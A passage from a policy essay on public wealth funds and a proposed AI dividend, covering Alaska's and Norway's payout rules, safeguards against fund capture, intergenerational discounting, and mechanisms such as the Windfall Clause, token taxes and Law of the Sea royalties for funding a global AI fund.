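| 2017 | more than $2,300 | $1,100 |
| 2024 | about $3,500 | $1,702, including an energy payment |
| 2025 | about $3,890 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $3,650 to $3,900 | $1,200, including $200 for energy |

The 2024 and 2025 figures in the middle column are estimates from the governor's budget proposals. Adjusted for inflation, the $1,000 dividend of 2025 was the smallest that Alaska had ever paid.

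### What the money pays for

Legislators have a serious defence for paying smaller dividends. Alaska has no state income tax or statewide sales tax, and its oil revenue has fallen. *Permanent Fund could run out of spendable money in three years* (Petersburg Pilot, 2023) explains that the state has avoided such taxes by drawing on the fund, reducing dividends and cutting services.

Under the governor's plan, the formula dividend would cost $2.4 billion from the general fund, compared with $1.4 billion for the state's education department, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Overview of the Governor's FY27 Budget* (2026). Paying both would have left a deficit of about $1.5 billion and cut the state's main reserve from $3.1 billion to $1.7 billion in a year, which the state could do only once or possibly twice.

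Spending on state agencies rose by 5.5% between the 2015 and 2026 fiscal years, which is a cut of 16.6% after inflation. So the money did not pay for a fast-growing bureaucracy either.

Critics of the cut object mainly to who pays for it. A smaller dividend takes the same sum from every recipient, whatever their income. A family of four received $9,800 less in 2026 than under the official estimate, which is about a fifth of a $50,000 income but only 2% of a $500,000 income. Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, has called the cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed". Seasonal workers from other states bear almost none of the cut, but they would pay an income tax or a sales tax.

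Using a 2026 study by Berman's institute, Keithley calculates that Alaskan households lose about $860 million for each $1 billion the state raises by cutting dividends, because federal income tax would have taken the other 14%. Keithley also calculates that a sales tax set higher in summer could raise the same amount and cost Alaskans about $680 million, since tourists would pay much of the rest.

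Alaska's cuts are hard to describe as capture, because they are lawful and public, and the money pays for schools, prisons and health care. Still, poor families lost the most, and the legislature chose the way of filling the budget gap that costs rich households the smallest share of their income. This choice doesn't prove that legislators meant to favor the rich, because an income tax is also unpopular with many Alaskans who would barely pay it.

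### Do dividends give a fund its own defenders?

*Oil to Cash* (2015), by Todd Moss, Caroline Lambert and Stephanie Majerowicz, makes the best-known case for direct payments as a protection against corruption. When oil money goes straight into a treasury, citizens rarely know how much there was or how much has vanished. If they each receive a regular, equal payment, they will notice when it shrinks and ask why, and a politician who has stolen from the fund will have to answer to millions of people. The book also proposes that the government tax some of the money back, so that it has to persuade taxpayers to fund its plans, as governments without oil must.

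For a long time, Alaska's experience seemed to show that paying dividends protects a fund. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend part of the Permanent Fund's earnings on the budget after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation, and 83 per cent said no. Alaska also had two other large savings accounts that paid no dividends. Together they held well over $10 billion in 2014, and legislators spent most of it before they cut the Permanent Fund dividend. By 2026 one account was empty and the other held about $3.1 billion, while the Permanent Fund held $91.9 billion.

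That comparison makes the dividend look somewhat better than it should, because the state had meant the other accounts for bad years and the constitution protects the Permanent Fund's capital with or without a dividend. But legislators could have spent the fund's earnings at any time by a simple majority, and until 2016 they mostly did not, most likely because they feared angering voters.

The defence then failed when the state badly needed the money, and Walker's veto stood. Walker dropped his re-election bid in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends and repayment of the cuts. Dunleavy has repeatedly proposed a dividend under the old formula, and the legislature has refused. Voters may have punished Walker, though the race had other issues, but in ten years they have not restored the formula. Many of them want large dividends, good schools and no income tax, and their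 representatives cannot give them all three.

Iran ran a larger experiment in December 2010, when it sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which it had subsidised with its oil wealth, and began to pay almost everyone 455,000 rials a month, a little over $40 at the time. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei put the payments at 29% of the median household's income. Iranians accepted price rises that might otherwise have caused riots. But the payments cost more than the higher prices brought in, and in 2014 the government asked better-off families to give theirs up. Only about 2.4 million people agreed, and some 73 million signed up to keep the money.

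The government therefore could not easily take the payment away, but it could let inflation shrink it. It left the sum at 455,000 rials for years, and within a decade the payment had lost more than four fifths of its value. Moss and colleagues recommend giving citizens a number to watch, but the number Iranians had, the sum in rials, did not reflect this loss. A right to a fixed share of income would have protected them better than a fixed sum did.

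Critics of direct payments worry instead that recipients will defend their cheques at the expense of the savings that fund them. Mongolia's voters rewarded promises that the country could not afford. In Alaska, Dunleavy, the most determined supporter of the full dividend, proposed taking more than $1 billion from the state's reserve to pay for it. The legislators who cut the dividend were protecting that reserve.

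Dividends therefore create a public that defends the payments. This also helps protect the fund against theft, which would shrink both the fund and the payments. But defending the payments conflicts with protecting the fund when a government can raise this year's payment by saving less. Moss and colleagues' argument works best for a fund whose capital the government already cannot spend.

### Which safeguards have worked

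**Constitutional protection of capital** has worked best in Alaska. Spending the fund's principal, which stood at $59.4 billion in June 2026, would require a constitutional amendment approved by two thirds of each legislative chamber and a majority of voters. No governor or legislature has managed to spend it, even in the worst budget years. However, the constitution protects only the principal's dollar value. The state is supposed to top it up for inflation every year, but the legislature must approve the transfer, and the 2026 fiscal year's transfer of about $1.5 billion was not made.

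**Independent management** stops ministers from picking individual shares. Norway's central bank manages the country's fund, and even the 2025 suspension did not let a minister order the bank to buy or sell shares in a particular company. But this independence lasts only until politicians change the rules, and Norway's parliament changed them within hours. 1MDB's directors had even less protection, because the man they needed to restrain could overrule them.

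**Publishing the holdings** can change what a fund does. Norway's fund lists every company it owns shares in. In August 2025 the newspaper *Aftenposten* drew attention to the fund's stake in an Israeli firm that services fighter jet engines, and within days the fund had sold its shares in 11 Israeli companies. By contrast, the public learned about 1MDB through leaked documents, years after the first thefts. Alaska publishes its fund's accounts monthly and its fees quarterly, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Transparency in Reporting*. This makes theft harder to hide, but it did not prevent the dividend cuts, which the legislature made openly.

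**Rights that people can enforce in court** give stronger protection if they cover the amount of the payment. The U.S. Supreme Court stopped Alaska from paying larger dividends to longer-term residents, and an Alaskan whose application is rejected can appeal. But since 2017 Alaskans have been unable to sue for the amount set by the dividend formula, because the state owes them only an equal share of whatever the legislature approves. A worker with a pro-rata pension has more protection because the law sets the sum from her own record, and she can challenge the calculation. Legislators could protect a dividend in the same way, though judges might then order payments that the state could not afford.

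In 2008, a group of governments agreed on the **Santiago Principles**, 24 voluntary standards for sovereign wealth funds. The standards include clear legal foundations, independent managers, public accounts, and openness about any investment decision made for reasons other than profit. Funds assess their own compliance. Libya and Equatorial Guinea helped write the principles, but neither became notably open as a result. 1MDB never signed up. It is hard to name a theft or diversion that the principles stopped, though journalists and opposition parties can cite them.

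Most of these safeguards are better at preventing theft than at keeping payments going. Najib was protected mainly by his control of the prosecutors, which he lost in an election. Alaska's legislators needed no protection from prosecutors because the constitution gave them the power to cut the dividend.

### Votes in AI companies

The U.S. Senate bill would leave the American AI dividend in the same position as Alaska's after 2017. Congress would have to approve the payments each year, so it could lawfully spend the $350 billion on something else. To prevent this, the bill would have to appropriate the payments permanently and give each recipient a right to her share. A later Congress could still repeal that law, but it would have to do so openly instead of approving smaller payments.

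Voting power is harder to protect. Norway's fund may not own more than 10% of the voting shares in a listed company, and it usually has far less, so it can complain to a company's managers but not replace them. The bill's commission would vote half of the shares in each large AI company. Its instructions list so many goals that a commissioner could justify almost any vote. An administration with influence over the commission could press a company to favour the administration's friends or drop a product that embarrassed it, without taking any money from the fund.

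Norway's parliament relaxed its principles partly because the shares at risk were so valuable. This suggests that a Congress that counted on AI shares to fund payments to every voter would find it even harder to pass a safety law that lowered the shares' price.

Disclosure would help more here than it did in Alaska, because politicians can hide a vote or a private phone call. Norway's central bank announces how it will vote five days before a company's annual meeting. The commission could do the same, give its reasons, and publish its contacts with the White House and Congress. Non-voting shares would remove the danger and still pay dividends. But the public would then own half of the AI industry without any say in how safely it operates, and giving the public that say is a large part of Sanders's purpose.

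## How much can be paid now without leaving less for later generations?

A fund can run down because it pays out more each year than it earns, even without theft or political capture. Governments try to prevent this with a payout rule, which limits how much of the fund they may spend each year. The right limit depends mainly on the fund's real return (its return after inflation) and how quickly the number of recipients grows.

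### The basic rule

Suppose a fund is worth F and earns a real return r. At the end of each year it pays out a share p of its value, divided equally among N people, and N grows at a rate n.

- Payment per person this year = p × F ÷ N
- Value of the fund next year = F × (1 + r − p)
- Number of people next year = N × (1 + n)

The payment per person therefore changes each year by a factor of (1 + r − p) ÷ (1 + n). It holds its real value when p = r − n, so the fund can pay out its real return minus population growth.

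With a 4% real return and 1% population growth, the fund can pay out 3% indefinitely. If it pays out 5%, it shrinks by 1% a year while the population grows by 1%. The payment per person then falls by about 2% a year and halves in about 35 years.

A fund the size of the Sanders fund, with $7 trillion for 340 million people, could pay each person $618 a year if it paid out 3% of its value annually. At 5%, the yearly payment would start at $1,029, drop below $618 after 26 years and keep falling. However, someone who got her first payment at 25 would be 82 before the 3% rule had paid her more in total. So most living voters would do better under the 5% rule, and the people who lose from it are mostly too young to vote or not yet born.

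Nobody knows the future return, so it helps to see what happens if a government guesses wrong:

| Real return | Yearly payment after 35 years, at 3% (starts at $618) | Yearly payment after 35 years, at 5% (starts at $1,029) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $436 | $358 |
| 4% | $618 | $511 |
| 5% | $872 | $727 |
| 6% | $1,227 | $1,029 |

### Income that will run out

The formula applies only to money already in the fund. A country with oil in the ground must also decide how much of each year's oil income to save.

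In 1977 the economist John Hartwick showed that a country can keep its consumption constant forever if it invests all its profits from an exhaustible resource in lasting capital, such as machines and buildings. Under this Hartwick rule, new capital replaces the resource as it runs out. The original model assumes a constant population, unchanging technology and machines that can substitute for the resource. Real countries meet none of these conditions exactly.

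The permanent-income approach counts oil in the ground as wealth available to spend now. Suppose a country has $100 billion in a fund and oil worth another $300 billion, and can safely spend 3% of its wealth a year. It would spend $12 billion a year from the start, although most of that wealth is still underground. If the oil price then collapses, it will have spent too much. Mongolia had similar trouble when it paid people out of mining income it had not yet received.

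Under a more cautious rule, often called "bird in the hand", a government spends only what the fund has earned. The same country would start with $3 billion a year and reach $12 billion only after it had turned most of its oil into investments. The people alive at the start get the least, which is hard to defend if they are also the poorest.

An AI company's high profits may run out too, if rivals catch up. Its market value is investors' estimate of all its future profits. A government that spends 5% of the market value of its AI shares each year is therefore taking the permanent-income approach, because it is counting on profits the company hasn't earned yet. If it spent only the dividends it received, it would be taking the bird-in-hand approach.

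### Norway's 3% guideline

Norway aims to spend, over time, no more than the expected real return on its oil fund. The government estimated that return at 4% in 2001 and cut the estimate to 3% from the 2018 budget. The Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026* explains that the government aims to spend about 2.7% of the fund in normal years, so that it can spend more in a recession and cut spending gradually if the fund loses value. The finance ministry estimates that spending under this approach averages 3%.

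Recent budgets have stayed close to the lower figure. The Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget* puts 2026 spending at 2.7% of the fund. For 2027 the government proposes spending 608.4 billion kroner, also 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026).

Norway is also still saving oil money. The original budget for 2026 expected 521 billion kroner of oil income to flow into the fund and 452 billion to flow out, so the fund would keep its entire investment return. Spending under the guideline is measured by a higher figure, 579 billion, which excludes temporary effects such as a one-off rise in tax revenue. Once the oil income ends, spending the full 3% would preserve the fund, but the amount per person would fall if the population kept growing.

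Spending can grow even when a country withdraws a fixed percentage of its fund each year. Between 2024 and 2026, Norway's spending from its fund rose from 10.2% to 13.1% of the economy outside oil and shipping, although it hardly changed as a share of the fund. The fund now pays for more than a quarter of the government's budget. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) notes that Norway's rule has a good reputation for protecting later generations, but warns that a large fall in the fund could force sudden cuts or excessive withdrawals. In early 2025, the fund fell from more than 20,000 billion kroner to just under 18,000 billion in about two months. Applying the 3% rule to the new value immediately would have required cutting about 60 billion kroner from the budget.

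### Alaska's 5% draw

Alaska applies its 5% limit to the fund's average value over five fiscal years. For the year that began in July 2026, the state averaged the fund's value over fiscal years 2021 to 2025, according to the *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) from the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC), which manages the fund. The average was $79.9 billion, so the draw is $4.0 billion.

Because the fund has grown since then, $4.0 billion is only about 4.3% of its value in June 2026. After a crash, the average would make the draw a larger share of the fund. If the fund lost 30%, the next draw, which APFC expects to be $4.1 billion, would take 6.4% of what was left.

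A 5% draw is sustainable only if returns average 5% plus inflation, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings*. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC) uses 5% plus inflation as its target return. Over the 42 years to December 2025, the fund returned 8.8% a year against a target of 7.8%. Over the last five of those years, it returned 7.9% a year, below a target that high inflation had raised to 9.5%.

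Alaska's fund can earn slightly less than its target and still keep the draw per resident constant. New mineral royalties add about 0.6% to the fund each year, and the population has recently grown by only 0.2% a year, so a real return of about 4.6% would be enough. The fund's real return has been about 6% over the long run but only about 3.5% over the last five years. I would not call a 5% draw reckless, but it leaves little room for disappointing returns, far less than Norway's 3%.

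In February, APFC (2026) published the conclusions of a study by its consultant, Callan, which simulated draws of 4.5%, 5% and 6%. A lower rate could support larger draws after just over a decade, because more money stays invested. Under the basic formula with steady returns, a 4.5% draw would take about 21 years to overtake a 5% draw. It may overtake sooner in the simulations because they include bad markets, in which a high draw can exhaust the money Alaska is allowed to spend.

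State Senator Stedman has proposed lowering the rate to 4.5%. *Brad Keithley’s Chart of the Week* describes a bill that would do this in steps of 0.1 percentage points a year, from 4.9% in fiscal year 2029 to 4.5% in 2033. A trustee of the fund said at a meeting in May that high oil prices would make such a cut politically easier, according to minutes from APFC (2026).

### Years without protection from inflation

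The yearly transfer that should protect the principal of Alaska's fund from inflation comes out of the earnings reserve, the account that holds the income legislators may spend. Over time these transfers matter a great deal, because a dollar from 1980 had the buying power of only 21 cents by 2026. A table that APFC (2026) prepared for its trustees shows how often the legislature has skipped them:

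| Fiscal year | Transfer due under the law | Transfer approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $577 million | none |
| 2022 | $2,420 million | none |
| 2023 | $4,179 million | $4,179 million |
| 2024 | $2,347 million | $1,413 million |
| 2025 | $1,736 million | none |
| 2026 | $1,562 million | none |
| 2027 | $1,491 million (estimate) | $1,491 million |

Legislators also approved no transfers in 2016, 2017 and 2018. In 2020 they transferred $4 billion more than the law required, but the total for 2016 to 2027 is still $4.6 billion short.

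Skipping these transfers did not take money out of the fund. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that APFC's chief executive, Deven Mitchell, told the trustees that the transfers only move money from the unprotected part of the fund to the protected part. The whole fund grew by 8% in the 2026 fiscal year, even after the state's draw. But skipping the transfers leaves more money where a simple majority of legislators can spend it. The missing $4.6 billion equals about a quarter of the earnings reserve.

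The yearly draw can come only from the reserve, so a few bad years could empty the reserve while tens of billions of dollars remain in the principal. APFC's *Trustee Paper 10* (2024) includes simulations of how likely this is. Every transfer to the principal makes it a little more likely. A single account with a constitutional limit on withdrawals would protect all the money without this trade-off.

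### The case for paying more now

Holding the payment constant forever may be unfair if later generations are much richer, because saving then takes money from poorer people and gives it to richer ones. If advanced AI makes the average person ten times as rich by 2070, it is hard to see why someone struggling with rent in 2027 should leave money in a fund for people living then.

Economists make this precise with a formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

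discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the yearly growth in income per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. δ is any extra discount on people's welfare only because they live later. Ramsey considered such a discount indefensible, and many philosophers agree, so δ is zero in the example below. Saving is worthwhile if the fund's real return is higher than the discount rate.

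At a 4% real return, $100 grows to $395 in 35 years. Its value in terms of today's needs depends on how rich people have become by then:

| Yearly income growth | Income after 35 years | Value of the saved $100 if η = 1 | Value of the saved $100 if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Unchanged | $395 | $395 |
| 2% | 2 times today's | $197 | $99 |
| 4% | 3.9 times today's | $100 | $25 |
| 10% | 28 times today's | $14 | $0.50 |

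At 2% growth, roughly what rich countries have been used to, saving is a good idea or about neutral. At 10% growth, saving is a very bad idea, and the fund should pay out its money quickly.

Returns and growth tend to rise together, which weakens this argument. An economy growing at 10% a year would probably offer investors a return well above 4%. If that return were also 10%, saving would break even again with η at 1.

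Uncertainty is a bigger problem. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 10% or zero. With η at 1, the saved $100 is worth $14 in the first case and $395 in the second, or about $204 on average, so saving is worthwhile even though it may well turn out to be unnecessary. In this example, paying out now is better only if the chance of zero growth is below about 23%. This reasoning requires the fund to hold its value if growth stops, which a fund of AI shares might not do.

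Growth may also be very unequal, so the formula should use the growth in the recipients' own incomes, not a world average. If AI raised American incomes by 10% a year and Malawian incomes by 1%, $100 saved for Americans would be worth $14 to them, but $100 saved for Malawians would be worth about $279. The case for saving would then be stronger for a fund that covers the whole world than for one that covers only Americans.

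But the same reasoning applies between people alive today. With η at 1, an extra dollar is worth 50 times as much to someone with a fiftieth of an American's income. Anyone who wants to pay more now because later generations will be rich should therefore want much of that money to go to poor people abroad. The farmer in Malawi may also earn more than 4% by buying a cow or paying school fees. If so, giving her cash today would do more for her grandchildren than leaving the money in the fund.

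### Funds and pay-as-you-go pensions

A government can also promise payments without saving anything. In a pay-as-you-go pension system, today's workers pay for today's pensioners and expect the next generation to do the same for them. The first pensioners get back far more than they paid in. Ida May Fuller of Vermont, who received the first monthly Social Security cheque in 1940, paid $24.75 in contributions and collected nearly $23,000 before she died at 100.

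According to the Hoover Institution essay, the United States originally planned to build up large reserves under the 1935 Social Security Act, but business groups and some politicians feared what the government might do if it invested them in private companies. Congress restricted the reserves to government bonds and within four years had largely switched to pay-as-you-go. The essay warns that any AI fund would face the same pressure to spend its assets early.

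A pay-as-you-go pension requires people who are not yet working to contribute from their future wages, under a promise they had no part in making. A fund leaves them assets they will own, and its payments come from company profits. If AI moves income from wages to profits, a fund gains while a pension system that relies on wage contributions loses.

An AI dividend funded by a yearly tax on AI companies would be somewhere in between. It would save nothing, but future governments could tax the companies' future profits, if they make any and are still in the country.

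Norway's government values the state pension rights that Norwegians have already earned at about 11,500 billion kroner, a little over half the value of the country's oil fund. Many countries have promised pensions on a similar scale with no such fund behind them.

### Accounts for Cherokee children

Another way to save for the young is to give each child an account, as the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians does with children's shares of its casino profits. Under the tribe's earlier rules, high school graduates could collect everything at 18, while others had to wait until 21. The tribe later began paying the money in stages because a very large payment can do an 18-year-old more harm than good.

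The sums are large because the money grows for 18 years. If payments began at birth at the 2012 rate of about $7,000 a year and earned a 4% real return, a child would have about $180,000 at 18, before tax. On the same assumptions, an AI dividend of $1,030 a year would grow to about $26,000. The $42 a year that the Sanders fund could pay everyone on Earth would grow to about $1,080, a substantial sum for a young person in Malawi.

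Alaska pays a child's dividend to an adult straight away. For some children, that may be better than a trust fund that pays out after they leave school, because the money can help them stay in school. In a 2010 study, the economist Randall Akee and colleagues followed children in the Cherokee area before and after the tribe began paying adults. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year for the parents led to about one more year of schooling for the child by age 21.

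Children's accounts move money from one part of a child's life to another, so they do not protect people who are not yet born either. Only capital that stays in the common fund is left for the next generation.

### A fund made only of AI shares

The payout rules of Norway and Alaska assume a wide spread of investments. Alaska's fund holds bonds, property and infrastructure as well as shares. APFC's review warns that the S&P 500 depends too heavily on a single sector, and it attributes some of the Alaskan fund's recent weak performance to owning fewer expensive technology shares than its benchmark. This caution cost Alaska money while technology shares were rising, but a fund that starts with only AI shares risks larger losses if they fall.

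After the dot-com boom, the Nasdaq index of mainly technology shares fell 78% between 2000 and 2002 and took 15 years to regain its peak. A fall of that size would cut a $1,030 payment to about $230.

The U.S. Senate bill would quickly pass falls in AI share prices on to recipients. It bases each year's payout on the average of the fund's month-end values in that same fiscal year, so nobody could know the exact limit until the year was over. If AI shares halved on the first day of the year, the $350 billion payout would drop to $175 billion. A five-year average like Alaska's would soften the cut for recipients but put the fund at greater risk. The payout would at first drop only to about $315 billion, which would be 9% of the fund's remaining value.

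Some of the shares may have no market price. The Treasury would then value them at least once a year, using the latest private transaction, an appraisal or another reasonable method. If investors became less optimistic between valuations, the payout would still be based on the old price.

Cash is a more immediate problem, because the fund would have to make its 5% payments without selling shares. A comparison with the two older funds shows how demanding this is:

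| Fund | Cash from interest, dividends, rent and similar income | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska, fiscal year 2026 | $2.0 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Norway, original 2026 budget | 461 billion kroner | 452 billion kroner |
| Sanders fund, if AI companies paid dividends at the rate Alaska earns on its shares | about $130 billion | $350 billion |

Norway's fund would narrowly pass the test in 2026 because it pays out so little. Alaska's would fail, even though its profits from selling investments were enough to cover the rest of the draw. Funds normally use such profits this way.

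Even $130 billion, or about $380 for each person in the United States, is optimistic, because it depends on AI companies paying yearly dividends of nearly 2% of their market value, as the shares in Alaska's fund did. Companies that are losing money, or need all their cash for new data centres, usually pay none. The fund's representatives on company boards could press for higher dividends, but half of every dividend would go to the other shareholders, and the companies would have less to invest in the growth that investors have already priced into the shares.

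Congress could solve the cash problem by letting the fund sell assets, or by limiting payments to the dividends the fund receives. If payments were limited to dividends, they might be close to zero in the early years, when the case for helping people is strongest, and then become very large.

Gradual sales would also spread the risk. If the fund sold 5% of its remaining AI shares each year and bought other investments around the world, it would replace about half of them in 14 years. The bill does not clearly forbid this, since it restricts only sales needed to make a payment. There is some reason to keep part of the AI holding, because AI shares should do best if AI takes many people's jobs, which makes them a kind of insurance for workers. Selling would also reduce the public's voting power in the companies.

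## What could bind AI-producing states to pay into a common fund?

A national AI fund can rely on a legislature to tax companies within the country, but a common global fund would have no legislature to do this, so somebody would have to agree to pay into it. Companies could promise the fund part of their profits, the fund could own shares in them, countries could tax the AI their people use, or AI-producing states could contribute under a treaty.

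*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) compares sharing money, sharing chips and data, and sharing access to AI models. Money is the most flexible option because people can spend it on things unrelated to AI. Access is easier for an AI-producing state to offer because it wins customers for that state's companies. But in early 2025, a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries.

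### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal asks only companies for their consent. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest that AI companies sign a binding contract before any of them becomes enormously profitable. A company would donate part of its profits if these ever reached an extraordinary share of the world economy. The rates, which are only illustrative, work like income tax bands:

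| Yearly profit as a share of world output | In a world economy of $120 trillion, roughly today's size | Share of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

In one example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It donates $488 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

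The clause would raise almost nothing today. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing even if they were one company and all of their $105 billion in annualized revenue were profit. To match the $350 billion a year that the Sanders fund might pay, a single company would need profits of about $2.9 trillion.

The total owed also depends on how many companies earn the profits. One company with profits of 4.5% of world output would owe about $850 billion. Five companies with profits of 0.9% each would owe about $48 billion between them, though their combined profits would be the same.

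A company has some reason to sign early, because the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) puts the present cost of the 2060 example at about $650 million for a company with a 1% chance of such profits. That was about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. In return, the company might gain public goodwill and face less risk of heavy taxes or expropriation abroad. At a 50% chance, however, the cost rises to about $32 billion, so the companies most likely to owe money have the least reason to sign.

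Signing does not guarantee payment either. Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, argues in *The Missing Institution* that companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits and game the threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of a company's affiliates, which would make it harder to hide money in a subsidiary. But a company that spends its income on research can still report small profits for years while its share price soars.

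The contract itself may be hard to enforce. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, considers a company that breaks its promise shortly before a windfall. A judge would have to estimate what the fund had lost, and might award very little if trillion-dollar profits seemed far-fetched. The company could also sell its technology to a buyer that had never signed the clause, and if the buyer acted in good faith, the court would not force the company to break that sale. Breaking the promise could cost the company less than keeping it. The analysis recommends promising a special class of shares instead, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something the fund can't buy elsewhere.

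OpenAI once had a similar commitment. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26% instead. That stake may turn out to be worth more than the profits above the cap would have been, but the change shows that a company can renegotiate a promise once keeping it looks expensive.

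### Shares in an international fund

Dennis and colleagues also describe an international body that would buy shares along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends. Yelizarova thinks shares are harder to evade than a profit pledge, because they give their owner a legal claim on future value. But the fund would have to buy early and guess which companies will profit.

A fund can buy listed shares at the market price without anyone's consent, but it needs money. Sanders's office valued half of the AI industry at $7 trillion, so 5% of the whole industry would cost about $700 billion, more than three times what rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2024. A fund could avoid this cost if companies gave it new shares, but that would require their agreement or a law like the Senate bill.

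A company could still move its most profitable work into a new business in which the fund owned no shares. The AI-producing state would also keep power over the shares the fund did own. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in response to the invasion of Ukraine. An international fund is unlikely to provoke a similar freeze, but its property would also depend on the laws of the countries where it was held.

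### Taxes where people use AI

A country does not need American permission to tax what its residents buy. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and companies often bill by. A 10% tax, for example, would raise ten cents on a $1 bill. Because the tax depends on where the user is, a company could not avoid it by moving its data centres to a low-tax country.

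A 10% tax on OpenAI's and Anthropic's worldwide sales would raise a modest sum, about $10.5 billion a year at their August 2026 revenue, or $1.27 for each person on Earth. The real figure would be lower because Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI sales between businesses. Countries where people spend little on AI would collect the least and would need a treaty to get a share of what others collect.

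It is also unclear who would end up paying the tax. If AI companies sell close to cost, they will probably add the tax to their prices. Kenyan users would then fund the Kenyan treasury, and American shareholders would give up very little. A company with large profit margins might absorb part of the tax to keep its customers. Irwin and colleagues want economists to model this.

They also expect companies to cheat. A company could split the same text into fewer tokens when it reports to the tax office, or leave out the hidden tokens that a model uses for reasoning. Irwin and colleagues propose three checks:

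1. The cloud company that runs the model compares the reported tokens with its own records.
2. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
3. As a last resort, auditors inspect the model's inner workings.

Only the last of these would work today, and companies will resist it to protect their secrets. Since the tax is a percentage of the bill, payment records might be a simpler way to check most customers. They would not cover a business that runs a free model on its own computers, and for these cases Irwin and colleagues suggest monitoring advanced chips.

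Retaliation may be the greatest obstacle. Canada planned a 3% tax on large digital companies' revenue from Canadian users. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, the day before the first payments were due. Irwin and colleagues think a coalition could better resist such pressure, noting that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. Europe might therefore be able to keep such a tax in place, but poor countries would still need it to share the money.

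### Contributions under a treaty

The simplest option for an AI-producing state is to tax AI profits at home and give more foreign aid. It could also promise a fixed contribution to a common fund. Its own legislature would have to approve the money, and no foreign court could easily force it to pay.

Rich countries have a poor record on aid. They have long had a United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income, but Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023. For the United States, 0.7% would be more than $200 billion a year. A tenth of the Sanders payout, by comparison, would be $35 billion.

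A treaty obligation is stronger than a target, and governments have already agreed to one that resembles a contribution from AI profits. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, gives coastal states the resources of the seabed up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and further where their continental shelf extends that far. Under Article 82, a state must share part of what it or its companies extract from the shelf beyond 200 nautical miles. Countries with broad shelves accepted this duty in return for recognition of their rights there.

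Under the terms reproduced by the Norwegian Offshore Directorate, a state owes nothing for a site's first five years of production. In the sixth year it owes 1% of the value or volume produced, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth year. Developing countries that are net importers of the mineral are exempt. The money goes through the International Seabed Authority, which must give particular attention to the least developed and landlocked countries, including Malawi, which is both.

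More than four decades later, nobody has paid anything. The first payments will probably come from Bay du Nord, an oil project about 500 kilometres off Newfoundland. It received its last regulatory approval on 20 November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bay du Nord oil project clears final regulatory hurdle* (2026). The Norwegian company Equinor will decide in 2027 whether to go ahead, and expects first oil in 2031. On that schedule, Canada would first owe money for 2036, and the rate would reach 7% in 2042.

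If the field produced the same amount of oil each year for 20 years at a constant price, Canada would owe 4.2% of the total value. The real share would be smaller, because oil fields usually produce most in their early years, and Canada would owe nothing for the first five years and little for the next few.

CP24's *Ottawa agrees to cover Bay du Nord oil project's UN fees* (2026) reports that provincial officials think the fees could reach C$1 billion. Canada's federal government has promised to pay them instead of charging the oil companies. Danielle LaBrash, a policy analyst at the International Institute for Sustainable Development, calls this "a direct transfer of wealth from Canadians to an international oil company". The treaty allows it because the state has the duty to pay. A similar AI treaty could leave American taxpayers paying while AI companies kept their profits.

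### Mining outside the treaty

The Law of the Sea Convention has stricter rules for the seabed beyond every country's jurisdiction. It calls this area the common heritage of mankind, and companies need a contract with the Seabed Authority to mine there. The United States has never ratified the convention.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an order to promote seabed mining under American law. According to The Tyee (2026), the American subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied for a permit that month and later expanded its application to cover 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. The head of the Seabed Authority replied that no state may mine there outside the convention. Greenpeace Canada (2026) reports that in May 2026 the responsible American agency nevertheless found that the application fully complied with its requirements.

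The Authority offers little as an alternative. Governments began negotiating its mining rules in 2014 and had not finished by June 2026. *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* adds that the Authority's finance committee produced a first draft of a plan to share the income only in 2024. Early income would first cover the Authority's running costs and compensation for developing countries whose own mines lose business.

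This is a worrying precedent for AI. If most countries signed a treaty and the main AI-producing state stayed out, its companies could carry on as before. The members would have to use trade rules or taxes against those companies.

### The Cali Fund and payment for genetic data

The Cali Fund is the nearest precedent for paying people when companies use their data. Drug, cosmetics and seed companies use genetic sequences from public databases to develop products. These sequences often come from plants, animals and microbes in poorer countries, and anyone can copy them without asking the country of origin.

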